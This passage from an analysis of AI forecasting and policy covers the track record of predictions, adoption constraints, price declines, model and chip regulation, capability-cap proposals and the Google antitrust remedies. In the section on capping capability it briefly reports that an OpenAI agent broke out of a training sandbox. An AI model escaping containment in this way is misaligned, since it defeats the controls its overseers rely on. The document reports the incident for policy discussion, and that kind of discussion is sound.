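| Oxford Economics, central case | In the assumed rate of spread across the economy | Gradual, over a decade or more |

### Predictions and results up to December 2026

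The AI Futures Project has graded the dated predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By the mid-2026 update, the figure had risen to 70–90%. These figures are averages of very different measures and depend on how the group chose to combine them, so the individual predictions are more informative.

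| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026 | Anthropic reached about $65 billion by the end of July |
| China brings its AI research together under state control from mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of this in their mid-2026 update |
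| Trouble in the job market for junior software engineers in late 2026 | Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen |
| A leading company withholds its best model from the public in January 2027 | Anthropic did so with Mythos in April 2026 |

On capability, *AI 2027* has been more accurate than its critics expected, though its timeline was somewhat too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. The proofs produced by internal models in 2026 make that look less certain, but they don't show that AI can run the whole research process. *AI 2027* also never presented 2027 as a safe bet. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

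AI companies' revenue has grown even faster than in *AI 2027*, which is strong evidence against the expectation that customers would hold back. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion in July 2026 was only 0.2% of the roughly $50 trillion that Potlogea and Ho say the world pays for labour each year. Revenue can therefore grow very quickly while most work stays the same. A Google study from July 2026 shows this pattern, according to Wolf Street's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026). People used AI in occupations that make up 88% of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, they used it for only 21% of tasks. They used it for more than three quarters of tasks in only 3% of occupations.

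Narayanan and Kapoor have been more accurate about AI's economic effect. SIEPR's *What's really happening with jobs*, a policy brief from a Stanford research institute, reports that unemployment among new US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and says AI may be partly responsible. But according to Forkast, the brief concludes that AI's effect on total employment remains small. For most office workers, 2026 probably looked much like 2025, but it did not for programmers, mathematicians or the people who maintain widely used software.

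Kokotajlo's older forecast, a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026 that he published in 2021, shows a similar split. Alexander later thought it could almost pass for a history of the period. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its technical predictions were eerily accurate, but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction, a criticism Kokotajlo accepted. One person's record is limited evidence that technical progress is easier to predict than social effects, but forecasters do have a longer series of measurements to extrapolate from for technical trends.

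### Forecasting panels and changed minds

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* complicates the idea that people predict technology well but its use badly. It examines a larger test, a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unusually confident in AI.

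| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

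The forecasters did fairly well on benchmarks, but even this enthusiastic group underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did. Since they underestimated one social response to AI, payment, and overestimated another, public attention, it would be a mistake to correct every forecast of impact in the same direction.

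The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel that covers both technical progress and adoption. In 2025 the panel's median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. That implies growth of roughly 30% a year, far slower than in *AI 2027* but far faster than factory electrification. An assisted hour is a loose measure, because AI could save anything from a few seconds to most of the hour.

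New evidence about capability changes some people's forecasts much more than others'. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel revised that forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Patel had already dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for weak models, so expecting capability sooner also means expecting economic effects sooner. The same mathematical results would change Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts much less.

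The researcher Ege Erdil remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Epoch AI had earlier explained that Erdil and Lifland disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much can be inferred from them. Because a model can pass a test without being able to do the job, this is a disagreement about capability, and Erdil's 2040 date reflects more than the time he expects diffusion to take.

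### Price as a third driver

Even if a model is good enough and its owner has a billion users, each answer may still cost too much to give away. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall is much larger than the average rate would produce, which is about 47-fold over 18 months.

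At the average rate, the time it takes for a price to fall by a factor of F is:

Years = ln F / ln 13

A task that costs $1 today would cost one cent in about 1.8 years. This is a rough estimate of how long a capability might stay in expensive products before a search engine or messaging app could offer it free. Lower prices also make models more capable in practice, because a user can afford to let an agent work longer, try several approaches and check its results.

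Price matters in *AI 2027*, where the biggest shocks to the job market follow the release of cheaper models rather than the most capable ones. GATE includes price through the computing power needed to replace a worker. By default, matching one person on the hardest task takes 10^24 operations a year, which would have required about $1 million worth of chips at the start of 2025. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, it would be about $77,000 after one year and $6,000 after two. The starting figure is very uncertain, and Epoch AI allows for it to be a hundred times higher or lower.

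The 13-fold estimate is for a fixed level of performance, so it does not mean that the newest models get cheaper at the same rate. Companies may also spend their savings on harder tasks. Once the price is a tiny share of what an answer is worth, further cuts matter little. Employers who pay $30 a month for Copilot and see few people use it would gain more from better staff training than from a price cut to $3.

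### A worked forecast

A simple calculation can show how much an earlier date for capability or access brings forward an effect on office work. Suppose a certain kind of work takes up 25% of all office hours. AI affects an hour of it if the worker has access to a suitable tool and the tool succeeds often enough to be worth using, say 80% of the time. Then:

Share of office hours affected = 25% × A(t) if p(t) is at least 80%, and zero otherwise

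A(t) is the share of office workers with access and p(t) is the tool's success rate. Both follow the logistic curve used earlier for adoption, with a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 1 per year. Access reaches its midpoint in the middle of 2029. For AI to affect 10% of all office hours, access must reach 40%, which it does in February 2029. The three kinds of work below differ only in when the success rate reaches 50%, which is at the start of 2025, 2028 and 2030 respectively. In each case, the success rate reaches 80% about 17 months later. All these numbers are invented to show the method.

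| Kind of work | Success rate reaches 80% | AI affects 10% of office hours | If capability comes a year sooner | If access comes a year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting messages | May 2026 | February 2029 | February 2029 | February 2028 |
| Preparing a report from company data | May 2029 | May 2029 | February 2029 | May 2029 |
| Running a project across departments | May 2031 | May 2031 | May 2030 | May 2031 |

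Better models would not bring forward the date for drafting messages, because the tool already works and workers are waiting for access. Wider access would not bring forward the date for running projects. For preparing reports, having capability a year sooner would bring the date forward by only three months, because access would then become the limit. If capability and access both came a year sooner, the date would be a full year earlier, in May 2028, although their separate effects add up to only three months.

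The calculation assumes that everyone with access uses the tool, which is optimistic given how few people with Copilot licences seemed to use it each week in early 2026. If only half of those with access used it, access would have to reach 80%, which is projected for November 2030. This would delay the date for drafting messages by 21 months but would not change the date for running projects.

Price can also delay the effect. Suppose preparing a report costs $2 when the success rate first reaches 80%, but the company that owns the channel will pay only two cents. If the cost falls 13-fold each year, it takes another 1.8 years to reach two cents, so the effect arrives in March 2031 instead of May 2029.

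A strict 80% threshold exaggerates how suddenly people start using a tool. Some tasks are worth attempting with a tool that works half the time, especially if mistakes are easy to spot. If the hours affected rise smoothly with both access and success, in proportion to A × p, then the effect of a small advance in access, as a share of the effect of advancing both, is:

Weight on access = (1 − A) / ((1 − A) + (1 − p))

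This version assumes both curves have the same slope. When 20% of workers have access to a tool that succeeds 90% of the time, the weight on access is 89%. When 90% have access to a tool that succeeds 20% of the time, the weight on access is 11%. Giving the two factors equal weight would be badly wrong in both cases. The right weight also changes over time, because a factor matters less as it approaches its ceiling.

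The same framework helps explain the disagreement between the published forecasts. GATE in effect sets access to 100% from the start, so only capability and computing power can cause delay. *AI 2027* assumes nearly the same for work inside AI companies, where this is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the access curve should also include training, reorganisation and changes to the law, which would move its midpoint much later. Their assumption fits a hospital better than a team of programmers. A forecast for the whole economy has to combine many kinds of work, each limited by different factors, so its date depends heavily on how common each kind is.

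### Indicators to track

The most useful indicators show which constraint is binding for a particular kind of work. Tests on whole tasks are better than benchmark scores for judging whether a tool is good enough to be useful. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member tested AI on parts of their own work, including moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. An AI agent did some of this but handled the footnotes badly. The staff member estimated a 10% chance that AI could do the whole task, even slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. A model that can help prove theorems may still fail at an office chore because it can't operate the software reliably.

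| Factor | What to measure | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whole tasks done to a usable standard, including the time needed to check them | AI could only partly move an article between websites in Epoch AI's test |
| AI research | Speed-up of engineers in controlled trials, and of research as a whole | Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up in coding |
| Access | Share of devices or licences that include a capable assistant | About 7% of Microsoft 365 seats had Copilot in July 2026 |
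| Use | Daily users, tasks per user and share of working hours | 16% of US employees used AI at work every day in August 2026 |
| Price | Cost of completing a fixed task, including failed attempts | A 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score |
| Economic effect | Output, hours, pay and hiring, compared with similar firms or workers | AI's effect on total US employment was still small in mid-2026 |

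These numbers are most informative together. If success rates on whole tasks rise but daily use stays flat among people without a built-in tool, poor access may be the reason. If use also stays flat among people who have one, the obstacle is more likely to be habit, training or the way their employer organises work. If use rises but output doesn't, researchers should check whether people are doing more low-value tasks or waiting for colleagues to review the results. A sudden rise in use after a price cut, with the same model in the same product, would suggest that price had been the main limit on use.

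Forecasters also need to record their predictions about adoption and economic effects as precisely as their predictions about benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They consider such capabilities necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. If forecasters also predicted how many people in each field would use an agent, and for what share of their working hours, they could tell whether a failed prediction was wrong about the agent's capabilities or about its adoption.

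## Where policy can intervene

Governments can try to influence AI's effects by regulating models and the chips that run them, the platforms that carry AI products, or the people and organisations that use those products. Regulating models can reduce a danger before it reaches many people, but at that stage nobody knows how people will use them. Once hospitals and law firms are using a model, problems are easier to see, but they are spread across thousands of workplaces.

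### Legal duties for model developers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Since August 2025, suppliers of new models have had to document them, give technical information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The supplier of such a model must also test it for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine suppliers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

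California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its July 2026 rate, Anthropic earned that amount in about eight minutes. SB 53 also requires developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so it is less suited to models that a lab keeps for its own research.

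Neither law makes developers get permission before they release a model. Both rely on training compute, which is easy to measure but is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to supervise more developers, including smaller ones.

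### The US chip rule

The United States also restricts exports of the chips needed to train and run large models. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design*, 2026). It also covers data centres that take on such customers later, and gives those that already serve them 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, says the aim is to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in other countries.

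The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Running continuously at 40% of top speed, they would take about a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's stricter duties begin. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to adapt or run a small model, but not enough in one place to train a leading model quickly. The rule also limits distribution, because an assistant with 100 million users needs many chips just to answer them.

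Gaps in chip rules can last a long time. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide licensing requirements. Quartz (2026) reports that this raised the question of whether Chinese companies had bought advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, BIS issued guidance that such purchases still needed a licence. The November rule formally ended most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights, so it does little about models that are already trained.

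### Proposals to cap capability

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply or what would happen if a lab did not.

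OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

Perplexity = e^L, where L = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next, and L is the loss. If p is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity that labs agree on.

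Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected that it covers only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Labs that had reached a cap on loss could therefore keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the objection does not defeat the whole proposal,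 but the limits would have to rely heavily on those other measurements.

Policymakers could instead limit the computing power that labs spend on improving models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work should count toward such a limit. They would rather include some harmless work than leave loopholes, since companies would have a reason to relabel their research. They exclude some product development and safety research, so a lab could keep serving customers while it slowed work on its next model.

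Any limit also needs someone to check that labs follow it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how labs divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk teams. That would make a voluntary limit more credible at Anthropic, but a lab that refuses to join could still overtake the ones that do. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after one of its agents broke out of a training sandbox in September. OpenAI says the pause put it at a real disadvantage against competitors.

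Capping future models would do little to slow the spread of current ones. OpenAI favours capping future models while letting current ones spread. It said in an earlier statement that AI at around today's level should "diffuse everywhere" with minimal additional regulation, and it put superintelligence in a separate category. The position is coherent, but it also suits a company that sells today's models to over a billion people.

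### Platform rules and the Google remedies

Regulators can change who gets access to a distribution channel, as the EU has done with WhatsApp and Android. They can also require platforms to show users a choice screen, or limit the contracts through which a company buys prominent placement. In the US case over Google Search, the court limited such contracts and extended the limits to generative AI, even though the violation concerned search.

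The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) extended the remedies against Google to AI products, over Google's objection that these were outside the markets it had monopolised. Chatbots had become a competitive threat to search engines between the two stages of the trial, and Judge Mehta did not want Google to carry its dominance over into AI. The government wanted to cover any product that used generative AI, which would have included parts of Gmail and Google Photos. The court chose a narrower definition, covering products that have answering questions on a wide range of topics, using public information, as one of their main functions. This includes Gemini and ChatGPT but probably not a tool that only edits photos.

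The table describes the main terms of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which apply in the United States for six years from early February 2026.

| Subject | New limit or duty | What Google can still do |
|---|---|---|
| App licences | Google cannot make phone makers install Gemini to get its app store | Pay them to install it |
| Exclusive deals | Google cannot pay phone makers or carriers to keep out rival assistants | Compete for the best position |
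| Linked payments | Payment for placing one Google product cannot depend on the placement of another | Buy each placement separately |
| Length | Placement deals can last no more than one year | Bid again every year |
| Apple and browser makers | Deals must let them promote rival assistants | Pay to be the default |
| Data | Google must share parts of its search index and user data with qualified rivals at marginal cost | Keep its algorithms, ranking signals and trained AI models |
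| Search results | Google must supply results for up to 40% of a qualified rival's US queries in the first year, and fewer later | Refuse queries that software generates |

Rivals can use the data and search results to improve AI assistants as well as search engines. This could help an assistant that has a good model but no search index of its own. But excluding software-generated queries may be a problem for AI agents, which often run several searches to answer one question.

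The judge declined to order a sale of Chrome or require choice screens, and rejected a complete ban on payments for placement because it would harm the companies that receive them. The Bing experiment partly supports the decision on choice screens, since Allcott and colleagues estimated that one would lower Google's share by only about a percentage point. One-year contracts may suit AI better than search, because the best assistant can change within months. Still, a start-up with a better model could easily lose an annual auction to Google. The contract limits also don't stop Google from putting Gemini in its own browser or AI answers on its own search page, which may be its most valuable channels.

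*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that the court found illegal conduct but let Google keep the tools it uses against competitors. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which supported the government in the case. The Justice Department had presented the ruling as a significant victory that would stop Google from using the same tactics for AI.

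Both sides nevertheless appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search*, 2026). It asked the court to suspend the duties to share data and search results during the appeal, and argued that it had won its default deals through fair competition (MediaPost, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). The Justice Department and a group of states want harsher remedies, and in July they asked the appeals court to reverse the decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states say that without a ban on payments Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying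 To Be Default*).

Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not set a date when the department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. The two sides were also still arguing in the trial court over how far the existing order goes, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. The contract limits last only until early 2032, so every year of argument over the details reduces their value to rivals.

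### Privacy and safety on open platforms

Opening a platform can speed up diffusion by letting people use their preferred assistant for tasks that need access to their phone, but it can also give more companies access to their messages, bookings and location. Suppose 100 million people let one assistant read their messages, and any such assistant has a 2% chance each year of a serious breach that exposes all its users. Breaches then expose an average of 2 million people a year. If the same people divide equally among five equally secure assistants, the average does not change, because the chance of at least one breach rises to about 10% but each breach affects only a fifth as many people. The average doubles if everyone gives access to two assistants, and it also rises if the new companies are less careful. Opening a platform therefore need not increase the total risk to privacy, but regulators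 have to watch how many assistants each person connects and how secure they are.

The Google judgment includes measures to limit this risk. The government and a technical committee must decide on privacy safeguards before Google shares any user data, and rivals must pass security checks and be recertified every year. Stronger safeguards could make the data less useful. The judgment allows for this trade-off by letting the court limit the number of data releases based partly on how useful they remain with the safeguards in place.

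To qualify, a company has to protect data, pose no threat to US national security and have a plan to compete. These checks don't test whether its assistant gives dangerous advice. Competition law is meant to give users a fair choice, so a regulator could meet that goal by opening a phone to five assistants, even if all five gave bad medical advice. Certification of assistants on Android is a partial exception, because it covers protection against hijacking.

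The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a safety duty for default assistants. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search, to assess systemic risks every year and before launching features that could seriously affect those risks. A more specific duty could require a platform owner to test an assistant inside the finished product, release it to a small share of users first and be able to switch off a faulty feature quickly. It would make sense to apply this duty only above a certain number of users, because a mistake by a small start-up's assistant reaches far fewer people.

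### Rules and support for users

Many rules about use were in place before chatbots existed. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers were already responsible for what they submit, so the judge didn't need a new law about language models. Sector rules can also account for context. A hospital may reasonably let staff use a model to draft appointment letters with little checking but forbid them to use it to calculate doses.

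Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harms that regulators have not thought of. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective AI system that reaches the market after that date can claim compensation without proving that its maker was negligent. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone who lost money because of bad investment advice. Lawsuits also work poorly for small harms to many people, since few would sue over an hour lost to a wrong answer.

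Training and public procurement can encourage useful adoption. In the Danish study, daily chatbot use was much more common where employers promoted it, though those employers may also attract staff who are keen to use chatbots. Public buyers can set conditions that an individual user cannot. NHS England, for example, could ask Microsoft to report Copilot's errors and show how it measured the time saved. Narayanan recommends public investment in what he calls the complements of automation, such as AI literacy, workforce training, open data and energy infrastructure.

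### AI Plus and national advantage

China's State Council set national adoption targets in its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, which covers areas including science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but it doesn't specify precisely how to calculate these rates. If officials count every phone with an assistant, China could reach its targets mainly through phone upgrades, with little change in how people work. A target for the share of working hours in which people use AI would be harder to reach this way, but it could still reward pointless use.

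The best-known argument for this kind of policy comes from Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist whose work O'Reilly drew on. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology across many industries, rather than by dominating the newest ones, and that this takes a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and mechanical engineering through its factories, and it became the leading economy. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, but it did not overtake the United States, which trained more software engineers and used computers more widely.

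If Ding is right, a government that worries only about which country has the best model is neglecting the larger source of advantage. Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, and AI Plus looks like an attempt to fix that. But a few historical cases can't establish a general law, and the advantages in those cases took decades to appear. A model that gave its owner a large military or cyber advantage within months could matter before diffusion had much effect. AI agents might also do some of the work of ordinary engineers, which would make training those engineers less important. The argument is also limited to national power, and a country could spread AI faster than its rivals and still do harm if the systems were unreliable.

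### Matching the response to the harm

The speeds in the table come from actual cases.

| Where policy acts | What it can reach | How fast it has acted | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and chips | A few developers and chip suppliers, sometimes before release | The chip rule took effect three days after BIS filed it, but 18 months after the gap opened. The AI Act took over five years from proposal to fines | Published weights, and faults that appear only in a finished product |
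| Platforms | Most people who use a phone, browser or messaging app | The EU ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp about eight months after the ban. The Google remedies took over five years from the lawsuit | Standalone products, and attackers who avoid large platforms |
| Use | Workplaces and professions with known risks | The New York judge fined the lawyers within seven months of ChatGPT's launch | Private use, and people who ignore the rules |

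A flawed default assistant can cause broad harm. The figures below are invented to compare policy responses. Suppose an assistant on 200 million phones answers five health questions per user each month. If one answer in a thousand is dangerously wrong, and one in a hundred of those leads to an injury, the assistant causes 10,000 injuries a month.

| Response | Time before it works | Injuries per month afterwards | Injuries in the first year |
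|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | None | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| The developer retrains the model | Three months | 5,000 | 75,000 |
| The platform blocks most health questions | One week | 1,000 | About 14,000 |
| Doctors and pharmacists warn patients | Six months | 8,000 | 108,000 |

In this case, the platform owner can act fastest because it controls the feature on every phone. Releasing the assistant to only 1% of users for the first two weeks would have prevented more injuries, with about 50 people hurt in that period instead of 5,000. Blocking the assistant takes away 900 million answers a month, nearly all of them without a dangerous error, and some people will find worse advice elsewhere. The platform owner should therefore block it only temporarily, while the developer fixes the fault. Opening the phone to rivals would let people leave the flawed assistant, but many never reconsider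 a default.

The comparison changes if only a few people intend harm. Suppose 20 groups want to use AI to break into a water company's systems, and each group with access to a capable model has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, then:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here n is the number of groups with access and p is each group's chance of success. These figures are also invented.

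| Response | Groups with access | Each group's chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 20 | 5% | 64% |
| Popular apps block dangerous requests | 15 | 5% | 54% |
| The developer restricts the model | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| The company repairs its systems | 20 | 1% | 18% |
| Restriction and repairs together | 2 | 1% | 2% |

Platform rules achieve little, because determined attackers can use another product. Restricting the model works best at first, but its benefit ends when someone publishes a similar model. The chance of a successful attack then returns to 64% if the water company has done nothing, but rises only to 18% if it has made the repairs. Restricting the model is therefore much more useful if defenders use the delay to make repairs.

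### Acting early or at deployment

The case for acting early on models is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw a faulty feature from a phone. A few leading developers are also easier to supervise than every possible user. Rules about deployment may not apply to a model that a lab uses only to build its successor, although capability could grow fastest there. A government that waits for evidence of harm from such a model might have too little time to respond.

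Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to intervene when AI is deployed, because they think a model's safety depends heavily on how people use it. A request for a marketing email doesn't show whether the sender plans to use it for fraud, but an email provider can check for a suspicious link or a false address. They also think attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations could make society more fragile. Narayanan argues that strict controls would make the eventual shock more sudden, because society would have had less practice dealing with the technology, and would concentrate power in the companies and governments that still had access. His alternative is resilience, which includes a free press, fair labour markets and better technical defences.

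Their argument is convincing for fraud, bad advice and most problems at work, where people can learn from small failures. It is weaker for an attack that could do great damage the first time it succeeds. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos supports parts of both positions. The restriction gave defenders a head start on attackers, but maintainers received reports of flaws faster than they could deal with them. A longer restriction would have given them more time, but money and skilled help might have helped them more.
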